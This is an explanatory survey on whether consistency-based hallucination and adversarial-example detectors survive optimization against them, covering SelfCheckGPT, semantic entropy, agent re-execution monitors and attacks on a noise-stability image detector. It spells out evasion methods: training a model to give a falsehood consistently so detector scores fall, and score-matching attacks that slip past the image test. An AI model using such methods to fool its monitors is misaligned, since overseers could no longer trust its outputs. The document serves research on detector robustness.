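# Do consistency-based detectors of hallucination and misbehaviour survive optimization against them?

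## What consistency detectors measure and what it means to optimize against them

A consistency-based detector flags an AI system's output when it changes under repetition, rewording, noise or re-execution. Most of these detectors look for hallucinations in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or that isn't supported by the evidence the model was given. Related detectors check for doctored pictures given to image classifiers, or for misbehaviour by AI agents (models that act through software tools). These detectors all rely on the assumption that an output based on real knowledge will come back if the system runs again, while an invented one will tend to change.

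Consistency-based detectors are attractive because they don't require known correct answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted a method for questions to which people might not know the answer, and the one they developed uses no labelled examples. It also requires no change to the model, which is why *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it as a safety gate in medical workflows.

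When a detector decides which outputs reach users, people have a reason to evade it. Someone who wants a false answer to reach a user can look for a version of it that the detector scores as stable. A developer who trains a model to score well on the detector may unintentionally teach it to produce such answers. Whether the score still separates good outputs from bad ones after this optimization depends on what it measures.

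### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed SelfCheckGPT, a detector for models whose users see only the generated text. The intuition behind it comes from how models complete sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, so repeated samples are likely to name different ones.

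The model writes its main response at temperature 0, where it picks the most likely words, and then writes further responses to the same prompt at temperature 1, where its choices are more random. Manakul and colleagues used 20 of these samples. The detector compares each sentence of the main response with each sample. In the most accurate variant, a language model reads one sample at a time and answers Yes or No to whether the sample supports the sentence. A Yes counts as 0, a No as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all the samples, so a sentence that gets 14 No answers and 6 Yes answers scores 0.70.

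SelfCheckGPT-NLI, a variant that needs less compute, makes the comparison using a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. The score is the average probability of contradiction.

The calculation uses no outside facts. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On that material, agreement among samples was a good but imperfect substitute for the reference text.

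### Semantic entropy

Short answers raise a different difficulty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implied the other (two-way entailment). Their procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if nothing matches.

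The last step is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, write this count-based version as −Σ (c/N) log (c/N), with c answers in a group out of N. The main version in the original work weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, and the two perform about equally well. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For ten samples the arithmetic looks like this:

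| How ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 × log 1 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.33 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.90 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 | 5 × (0.2 × 1.609) | 1.61 |

If all ten answers differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. An operator picks a threshold and flags any question whose entropy exceeds it.

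The entropies in the table do not depend on whether the answers are right. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33 whether the nine matching answers are correct or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their target is narrower than hallucination in general. They look for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that a different random seed would have changed them. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes correctly names as KRAS G12C and sometimes as G12D. They exclude errors that a model learned from bad training data and cases where it misleads in pursuit of a reward. A wrong answer that the model gives every time, called a self-consistent error, has an entropy of zero.

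The grouping step can also make the opposite error and separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the full date in two samples and only the year in a third. The procedure put the full date and the year in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and Ciosek and colleagues consider ten answers per question impractical for many uses. Fewer samples make the score coarser; with five, the count-based entropy can take only seven values. If a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten, all the answers will agree in about 35% of ten-sample draws, but in 59% of five-sample draws.

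### Images and agents

Consistency detectors are also used outside text. For an image classifier, the detector adds random noise to the picture and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. For an agent, a re-execution monitor runs the task a second time in a changed context and checks whether the agent takes the same action. These detectors compare different things (a class label, a meaning or an action), but they all use the consistency of the output as a proxy for its quality.

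### How to score a detector

Suppose a semantic-entropy detector has scored fourteen answers. Four are false and score 1.61, 0.90, 0.50 and 0. The other ten are true, and of these seven score 0, two score 0.33 and one scores 0.69.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random bad output higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Here, the 4 false answers and 10 true ones form 40 pairs. The false answers at 1.61 and 0.90 each score higher than all ten true ones, the one at 0.50 scores higher than nine, and the one at 0 ties with seven and scores lower than three. The total is 32.5 out of 40, an AUROC of 0.81.

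AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working system has to use one, so the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures more directly how the detector will perform in use. If the operator can tolerate wrongly flagging one true answer in ten, the threshold can be set just above 0.33, and the detector catches three of the four false answers, a detection rate of 75% at a 10% false-positive rate. If no false alarms are acceptable, the threshold has to be above 0.69, and the detection rate drops to 50%.

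No useful threshold catches the false answer with an entropy of 0, because a threshold low enough to catch it would flag every answer. Such false answers occur in practice. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors with false-positive limits from 1% to 15%. On a dataset of financial summaries, 99% of the hallucinated cases had all their samples in a single group and therefore an entropy of 0. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the share was 39%.

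### Accuracy then and now

The first results were encouraging. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, most of them about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. The best SelfCheckGPT variant detected inaccurate sentences with an area under the precision–recall curve of 93.42, against 72.96 for guessing. This measure is not comparable with AUROC, because guessing scores the percentage of sentences that contain an error, which here was 73%. On a harder version of the task, which counted only major errors and left out entirely invented passages, the detector scored 53.19, against 29.72 for guessing.

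Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. The alternatives they tested, including asking the model whether its own answer was true, all scored just under 0.70.

Later measurements are mostly lower. In the broadest, *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with one shared set of samples. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 depending on the model, and SelfCheckGPT-NLI between 0.63 and 0.74. Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models. It measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own probabilities, and it needs no resampling. The best probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, also beat semantic entropy on all four models, but they need labelled examples for training. Another benchmark,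 *BEACON* (2026), puts semantic entropy at 0.595 and its approximations of SelfCheckGPT at 0.579.

On GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any of these, Pawar and colleagues found that the standard form of semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets. The scores were low partly because they grouped answers by the similarity of numerical embeddings rather than by entailment, and a single wrong digit barely changes an embedding. On handwritten cheques and financial summaries, the sampled answers did vary, but the grouping hid the variation. A version that keeps the degrees of similarity, instead of forcing each answer into a group, raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on the summaries.

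Labels are another source of disagreement. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors under two definitions of a correct answer, word overlap with a reference answer and a language-model judge's verdict. Human raters agreed with the judge far more often than with word overlap. Some detectors lost as much as 45.9% of their AUROC under the judge's labels, but semantic entropy held up comparatively well, with an average AUROC of 0.76 on one model and 0.71 on the other. Simple statistics on answer length did about as well as the sophisticated detectors.

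Small tests can rank detectors unreliably. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tests four detectors on two compressed models with three billion parameters each. Semantic entropy ranked last on one model and first on the other. The models answered only 12 and 5 out of 200 questions correctly, so the 95% interval for the lower score is wide, from 0.50 to 0.86.

| Work | Models | Samples | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | SelfCheckGPT-NLI (AUROC) |
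|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral (7–70 billion parameters) | 10 | 0.79 | – |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 8B; Mistral 7B | 10 | 0.76; 0.71 | – |
| Li and colleagues, question answering | Llama 3 and Qwen3 (3–14 billion) | 5 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 10 or 20 | 0.48–0.62 | – |
| Mittal and Mittal | Llama 3.2 3B; Qwen2.5 3B | 5 | 0.69; 0.89 | 0.72; 0.86 |

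Some results outside the table are better than those in it, and some are worse. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used five answers from a small Qwen model to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. Semantic entropy reached 0.75 and plain agreement 0.78 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs solvable and unsolvable problems equally. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) got 0.638 AUROC from agreement between samples, but semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct answers, the reverse of what it should do. The study used models of at most three billion parameters and only 600 responses.

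In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the worst result, with several detection methods scoring below 0.55. But they kept only examples on which repeated generations agreed, which removes the disagreement a consistency check depends on.

These studies differ in models, samples, labels and grouping all at once, so they do not show why the scores fell. Even before anyone optimizes against it, the detector an attacker faces in 2026 often ranks a false answer above a true one only about six or seven times in ten.

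### Who optimizes, and what they can change

The score depends on the model's input and on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Different optimizers control different parts of the input and weights.

An input attacker can change what the model reads, such as the user's prompt, a retrieved document or the pixels of an image, but not the model's weights or the detector. The attack succeeds if the input leads to a bad output that the detector scores below its threshold.

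A model-side attacker can change the weights while the detector stays fixed, for example by retraining a freely downloadable model and republishing it. This attacker has much more freedom than one who must find a trick for each wording of a question, because they can build a falsehood into the model that it repeats under many wordings.

Training pressure also changes the weights, but it can arise without anyone intending evasion, whenever the reward or the training labels depend on the detector's score. For example, a developer who wants fewer hallucinations might reward a model for low semantic entropy. Suppose the model's ten answers to a question split 6/3/1, and the six are correct. Training can lower the entropy from 0.90 to 0 by moving all ten to the correct answer or by moving all ten to the wrong answer that three of them already gave. Both changes earn the same reward. A correctness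 check would tell them apart, but it requires an answer key, and the developer chose the detector to avoid needing one.

### Static and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the attacker produces a bad output by some standard method that takes no account of the detector, and the detector then checks that output. An adaptive attack targets a particular detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of that defence.

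The difference has decided many results in image classification, where the usual threat is an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that it looks the same but receives the wrong label. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. A paper's report that a defence withstood an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless one checks what the attacker optimized.

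In the basic method, the attacker defines a loss, a number that grows as the attack gets closer to its goal, and computes its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises that number fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, pulls the input back if it has moved too far from the original, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. To make the attack adaptive, the attacker includes the detector in the loss, so that each step also lowers the detector's score.

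Consistency detectors use random noise or random samples. The standard way to attack through such randomness is to average the gradient over many random draws and follow the average. Tramèr and colleagues describe this method, called expectation over transformation. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed gradually, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap would help, but adaptive attacks on language models still exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the lesson to defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and against prompt injections, instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

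The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal despite the defence. In the earlier example, the threshold was just above 0.33 and one of the four false answers passed without any attack. Suppose an attacker now rewords the questions, and the four answers are still false but score 1.61, 0.33, 0 and 0. Three of the four pass, so the success rate is 75% and the detection rate falls from 75% to 25%. The AUROC falls less, from 0.81 to 0.63, because the one false answer still above the threshold scores higher than every true answer. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the answer that passed before the attack is excluded, the attacker succeeded in two cases out of three.

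## Theory: what agreement can and cannot show

If a detector uses only the distribution of a model's answers, it gives the same score to any two models with the same distribution. It can then tell wrong answers from right ones only when the wrong answers disagree with one another. An optimizer can remove that disagreement without making the answers true. This suggests that no detector based on agreement can survive optimization against it, but the strength of the argument depends on what information the detector uses and how hard the disagreement is to remove.

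### Equal distributions, equal scores

As noted earlier, a nine-to-one split has the same semantic entropy whether the nine matching answers are right or wrong. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking models' written reasoning, proves a general version of this. The detector is D = g(R), where R is the record of a model's responses to a fixed family of queries and g is any rule that turns R into a score. If two models respond identically to every query in the family, their records are the same, so g returns the same score for both. Neither more samples from the same queries nor a more powerful g can distinguish them.

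Agreement is evidence of truth only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found reason to think that many did. They tested semantic entropy on every kind of error, including the repeated errors it can't catch. It still beat a trained classifier that could catch both repeated errors and arbitrary ones, which vary between samples. They inferred that arbitrary errors were a principal category. *DECK* (2026) sorts hallucinations by whether the model repeats them and how much probability it gives their words. Its "entrenched" errors, which are both repeated and confident, evade agreement scores and probability scores. If nobody could know the answer, a second model acting as judge is likely to miss an invented answer too.

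In theory, a model can bring the entropy of its answers to zero by always repeating any one answer. Which answer training settles on depends on where it starts. Suppose the model has an adjustable number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax function. Gradient descent on the entropy H then raises an answer's number only if its probability is above e^(−H). If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is 0.90 and the cut-off is 0.41, so only the leading answer's number rises. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes wrong more often while its detector score improves. Real models share weights across questions, so training need not follow this path exactly.

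Scatter across samples can also disappear when nobody is targeting it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studies models after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Among answers with an average word probability of at least 0.95, agreement across ten samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535 on one model and 0.516 on another. Selecting confident answers removes much of the disagreement in advance, so these figures understate how well agreement works overall. But on the same answers, the spread of the model's next-word probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732. Two models can give the same answers equally often but assign different next-word probabilities, and a detector that reads those probabilities can tell the models apart. An optimizer could target that signal as well.

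Chakrabarti (2026) points out in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a score computed from one model's probability distribution has no term for how far that model disagrees with a stronger one. In Chakrabarti's experiments, the model's uncertainty and this disagreement still both jumped at the first fabricated claim in a response. The uncertainty then halved within one token (a word or part of a word), while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the fabrications that followed.

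### Asking in more than one way

The argument is strongest against a detector that repeats one prompt. A detector that rewords the question, or changes the context around it, draws from a different distribution each time. The proof in *SIFT* still applies, but its condition is harder to meet, because the false answer must now persist across every version the detector might use. If it persisted independently through each rewording with probability 0.8, it would persist through five with probability 0.33 and ten with probability 0.11.

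The weak point in that calculation is the assumption of independence. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family, on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, varying the order of the options, the order of the worked examples or the wording. On a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% in every arrangement, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Rewording would expose many of those errors. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, most errors persisted across the variations. On a medical question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, but the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

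Ganesh and colleagues also compared the average scores of four detectors, one of them adapted from SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. They conclude that such techniques detect consistency, not correctness, though the results better support the weaker claim that they detect consistency more than correctness. Averaging over whole models may also hide some predictive power.

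Using several prompts therefore makes a stable falsehood harder to produce, but how much harder depends on the optimizer. An input attacker who has found one misleading phrasing may lose the effect when the detector rewrites it, but a planted false document still works if the detector rewords only the question. A model-side attacker can train on hundreds of rewordings, and the result then depends on whether the falsehood carries over to rewordings left out of training.

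A more ambitious check compares answers to related questions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) rests on the premise that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features of a language model satisfy. If "cats are mammals" is probably true, its negation should be probably false. The method trains a probe on the model's activations, without labels, to respect this relation. For each question the probe assigns a probability p⁺ to the version answered "Yes" and p⁻ to the version answered "No", and training minimizes

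[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes probabilities near one half. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can make both terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and swaps them when it doesn't. It can therefore score perfectly without detecting whether the answer is true.

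The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. In an experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. Resampling detectors work differently from these probes, but they also assume that truth can be identified by its consistency. Testing other relations as well as negation would exclude some arbitrary features, but a falsehood that the model also applies to related questions would still pass.

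### Random noise and the worst case

An image classifier can give an image the same label under thousands of random disturbances and still misclassify another image very close to it, so this agreement does not show that the classifier is safe. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain this through the geometry of high dimensions in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*.

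A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. A boundary separates the region the classifier labels "cat" from the region it labels "aeroplane". Let the boundary be flat and lie at distance ε from the image. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary needs a change of length ε to cross it. Random noise of length δ spreads over all 3,072 directions, so only about δ/√n of it, or δ/55, points along the one direction that matters. Noise five times as long as the attack typically covers less than a tenth of the distance. For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

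½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With δ five times ε, this comes to about 3 in 10²⁸.

Real networks are less extreme. Sutton and colleagues trained classifiers to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of this size, and found that a small deliberate change could flip the label of about 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 samples of random noise on each of those images. Noise up to twice the length of the successful change flipped the label at least once for 0.17% of the images, noise up to five times as long for 2.6%, and noise up to ten times as long for 41%. The flat model predicts far fewer flips at ten times the length, so the boundaries must bend. With much larger images from ImageNet, noise up to ten times as long flipped the label for 2.5% of images on one network and 1.4% on another.

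A noise-based detector reverses this situation, because the image may already be on the wrong side of the boundary and the detector relies on noise to move it back. The same formula applies, with ε now the distance by which the attacker has overshot the boundary. If the attack stops at the boundary, noise flips the image back as much as half the time, which is easy to notice. In the flat model, an overshoot of a twentieth of the noise radius reduces that chance to about 1% at most, and a tenth of the radius reduces it to about one in ten million. A static attack that makes the smallest successful change may therefore produce images that look fragile under noise, even if a slightly larger change would not.

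The result depends on typical images lying some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that in a model where that distance shrinks to zero, the chance that random noise changes the label stays fixed however many dimensions there are. The formula also covers only labels, whereas a detector that measures how the class scores shift under noise may pick up movement that never reaches the boundary. None of this transfers directly to language, where the input is a string of words and the detector often resamples the output instead of disturbing the input. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) even argue that fragile image classification and hallucination are opposite extremes, with fragility coming from boundaries that are too sharp and hallucination from prompts that constrain the output too little.

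### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attacked image is equivalent to classifying it correctly, up to a factor of two in distance, if computing time is unlimited. This holds even though detection sounds easier, since the detector only has to raise an alarm.

Let the detector be a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From this detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

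1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. A search within ε/2 of the altered image will find an image the detector accepts, because x itself is in range. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε from x, and within that distance the detector accepts an image only with the correct label, so the search recovers the label of x. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

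The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 gets a different label. This is a consistency detector that searches exhaustively instead of using random noise, and its guarantee comes from the classifier's robustness. It also rejects some unaltered images.

In practice, though, nobody can run the constructed classifier, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the reduction is still informative because it needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A surprising claim about detection therefore deserves as much doubt as the equivalent claim about classification.

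Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One had a 5% error rate on clean images, wrongly flagged up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks at distance 4. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector handles at least 56% of images correctly, which implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2. The best available classifier had 10% accuracy at that distance. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. Where robustness was mathematically proven, the results closely matched the factor of two, with figures of 39% for a classifier at one distance and 37% for a detector at twice that distance.

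Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works, because a modest claim can still be false. A noise-stability detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019 passed because its implied accuracy of 66% was below the 79% that classifiers had already reached. The check also requires a measure of distance between inputs and error rates at a fixed threshold, which an AUROC alone doesn't provide. Freely rewritten prompts stay within no obvious radius, and the theorem doesn't cover attackers who change the model's weights.

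### Learning from true statements and from labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to recognize a language model's hallucinations when its only examples are true statements. They model this as a game with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world, K, and a set G of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K. At each step, the detector receives one statement from K, may check whether particular statements belong to G or to any world on the list, and guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct after some finite number of steps.

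Karbasi and colleagues prove that success is possible exactly when a learner could identify K itself from the same stream of true statements. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can do this exactly when every world on the list has a finite set of telltale statements, meaning that no other world on the list both includes all of them and lies entirely within the first.

Detection fails, for example, when the list of possible worlds contains every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the model can produce every number. The adversary presents 1 over and over. If 1 is the only truth, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates". The adversary then adds 2 and alternates between 1 and 2 until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, then adds 3, and so on. If at some stage the detector never gives that verdict, the adversary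 adds no more numbers and the detector is wrong about a finite world. Otherwise, the adversary eventually presents every number, so the true world is the set of all whole numbers. The model makes no errors in that world, but the detector has output "hallucinates" infinitely often.

Other lists are solvable, such as the one made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the numbers presented so far eventually identifies the right world. This list meets Angluin's condition, although Karbasi and colleagues give it as an impossible case.

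The game leaves out prompts, noise in the data and limits on computation, and the detector judges the whole model once instead of scoring each answer. The game also leaves out how often the model produces each statement, which is what a consistency detector measures. Adding those frequencies would not help the detector in the example, because the adversary can keep them the same whichever world is true. They could help only if something linked frequency to truth, and the equal-scores argument depends on the same assumption.

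With labelled errors, however, a detector can succeed for any list of worlds, provided it receives every possible statement in turn, each marked true or false. It reports hallucination as soon as it receives a statement marked false that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback. But the procedure is close to a lookup table, and it misses a falsehood until the label for that statement arrives. They leave open how many labels a practical detector needs and whether it can tolerate mistakes in them.

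Neither half of the result predicts how often a detector will fail in use. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly notes that its own impossibility theorem for rules on model outputs sets no minimum average error and does not determine how likely a successful attack would be or how many resources it would take. A detector that must fail in some cases could still catch most of the errors that a particular attacker has the resources to produce.

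## Controlled attacks on a noise-stability test for images

Showing an image classifier several noisy copies of one picture is much like asking a language model the same question several times. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used noisy copies to detect adversarial examples and reported a detection rate of 99%. Within about a year, two groups had independently found attacks that cut the rate to 2.2% or less. The test is simple enough for readers to follow the arithmetic of each attack, including the mostly unsuccessful one that Roth and colleagues tried themselves.

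### How the test works

An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. To get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", an attacker changes the pixels slightly until the dog score exceeds the cat score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of small repeated steps described earlier. It reduced the accuracy of the best network that Roth and colleagues tested from 96.2% to 2.6%.

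Roth and colleagues suspected that these changes fit the exact pixels of an image too closely. If so, random noise should spoil the fit and move the scores part of the way back towards the true class. Their measurements supported this. They found a narrow cone of wrong predictions around an attacked image, surrounded by predictions of the true class. However, noise did not on average make the true class the most probable one again, so the detector had to measure how far the scores moved instead of checking whether the label changed back.

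Let z(x)ᵢ be the score of class i on image x, and let y be the class the network predicts. The gap between a rival class i and the predicted class is

Δᵢ(x) = z(x)ᵢ − z(x)ᵧ,

which is negative because the predicted class has the highest score. The detector adds random noise δ to the image many times and averages the change in the gap:

Tᵢ(x) = E[Δᵢ(x + δ) − Δᵢ(x)].

A large Tᵢ means that noise moves the scores towards class i. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues rescale Tᵢ using its mean and standard deviation on ordinary images for each pair. They then set thresholds that keep false positives below a chosen rate, and the detector rejects an image if the rescaled Tᵢ exceeds the threshold for any rival class.

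If the scores were a linear function of the pixels, zero-mean noise would not change the gap on average, so Tᵢ would be zero for every image. The test therefore depends on how sharply the network's scores curve around an attacked image.

In the full version, the noise comes from several sources, such as Gaussian and uniform noise of different strengths. The detector draws 256 samples from each source and takes a majority vote among the sources. On the best CIFAR-10 network, it caught 99.1% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, did slightly better against a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the detector caught 91.6% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 4.8% of ordinary ones.

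### Splitting the statistic in two

Tramèr and colleagues began by asking what an image needs in order to pass. They wrote out both gaps and regrouped the terms:

Tᵢ(x) = E[z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ] + [z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ] = s₁ + s₂.

The first term, s₁, is the rival class's average lead over the predicted class under noise. It is negative when the prediction usually stays the same under noise, and large and positive when noise often changes it. The second term, s₂, is the predicted class's lead on the image without noise, which measures the network's confidence. The image passes if the two terms nearly cancel, meaning the predicted class leads by about as much with noise as without it.

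The following invented numbers show how this works for one rival class, without the rescaling and with a threshold of 3:

| Image | s₂ (lead without noise) | s₁ (rival's lead under noise) | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 6 | −5 | 1 | Passes |
| Attack that maximizes confidence | 25 | −12 | 13 | Rejected |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Rejected |
| Attack that maximizes confidence under noise | 30 | −24 | 6 | Rejected |
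| Attack that copies ordinary scores | 6 | −4 | 2 | Passes |
| Attack that copies ordinary scores under noise | 6 | −6 | 0 | Passes |

PGD behaves like the attack in the second row. Its loss keeps improving as the wrong class's lead grows, so it keeps increasing that lead after the label has changed. Under noise, the wrong label still leads by 12, compared with 5 for the ordinary picture's label, but the detector rejects the image because noise reduced its lead by 13. Measurements by Roth and colleagues fit this account. Their PGD images were on average slightly further from the nearest class boundary than ordinary images were (0.37 against 0.27), so closeness to a boundary does not explain why they were detected.

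The Carlini–Wagner attack resembles the third row. It makes the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the boundary, where the wrong class scores barely higher than the true class and noise puts the true class back on top. To avoid both problems, an attacker needs an image whose wrong label has about the same confidence and stability under noise as the correct label of an ordinary picture.

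### The adaptive attack that failed

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They used expectation over transformation, the gradient-averaging method introduced earlier, which had defeated another randomized detector. Each attack step averaged the PGD loss over 100 copies of the image, with noise drawn from the same distribution the detector uses. Detection on the best network fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. On two smaller networks, detection rates under this attack were 75.5% and 81.3%. The researchers also tried following the gradient through the test statistic, but averaging the ordinary loss worked best. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it.

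The result looked plausible. Roth and colleagues had added a second step that guesses a rejected image's true class from the direction its scores moved. With this step, the network correctly classified 56.0% of the adaptive attacker's images. Adversarial training, the standard defence, gave the same network 55.2% accuracy against plain PGD. The claim also passed Tramèr's plausibility check.

The attack failed because averaging over noise corrected only one of the two terms. The averaged loss rewards a large lead for the wrong class on the noisy copies, which makes s₁ strongly negative. But it also raises the lead on the image without noise, and it does not limit s₂. In the fourth row of the table, the wrong class leads by 24 under noise, far more than in any ordinary picture, but the detector still rejects the image because the lead was 30 without noise.

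An attacker could optimize this loss perfectly and still be detected. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that a better value does not imply a more successful attack. More computation does not solve this problem. Roth and colleagues had found that detection of plain PGD stayed nearly constant from 10 to 1,000 steps, which could mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack optimizes the wrong objective.

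### Score matching

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from a different class, recorded its scores for all ten classes, and altered the attacked image x′ within the 8/255 limit to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of scores. If the lists match, x′ gets the class of xₜ, which is the wrong label for x′. Its confidence is also ordinary, because xₜ is an ordinary image. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's thresholds or decide how confident is too confident.

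This attack fooled the classifier every time. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of the images. With ten sources, which required thousands of noisy copies per image, it caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the drop to the thresholds, which the defender had to adjust to keep the false-positive rate fixed when combining the sources.

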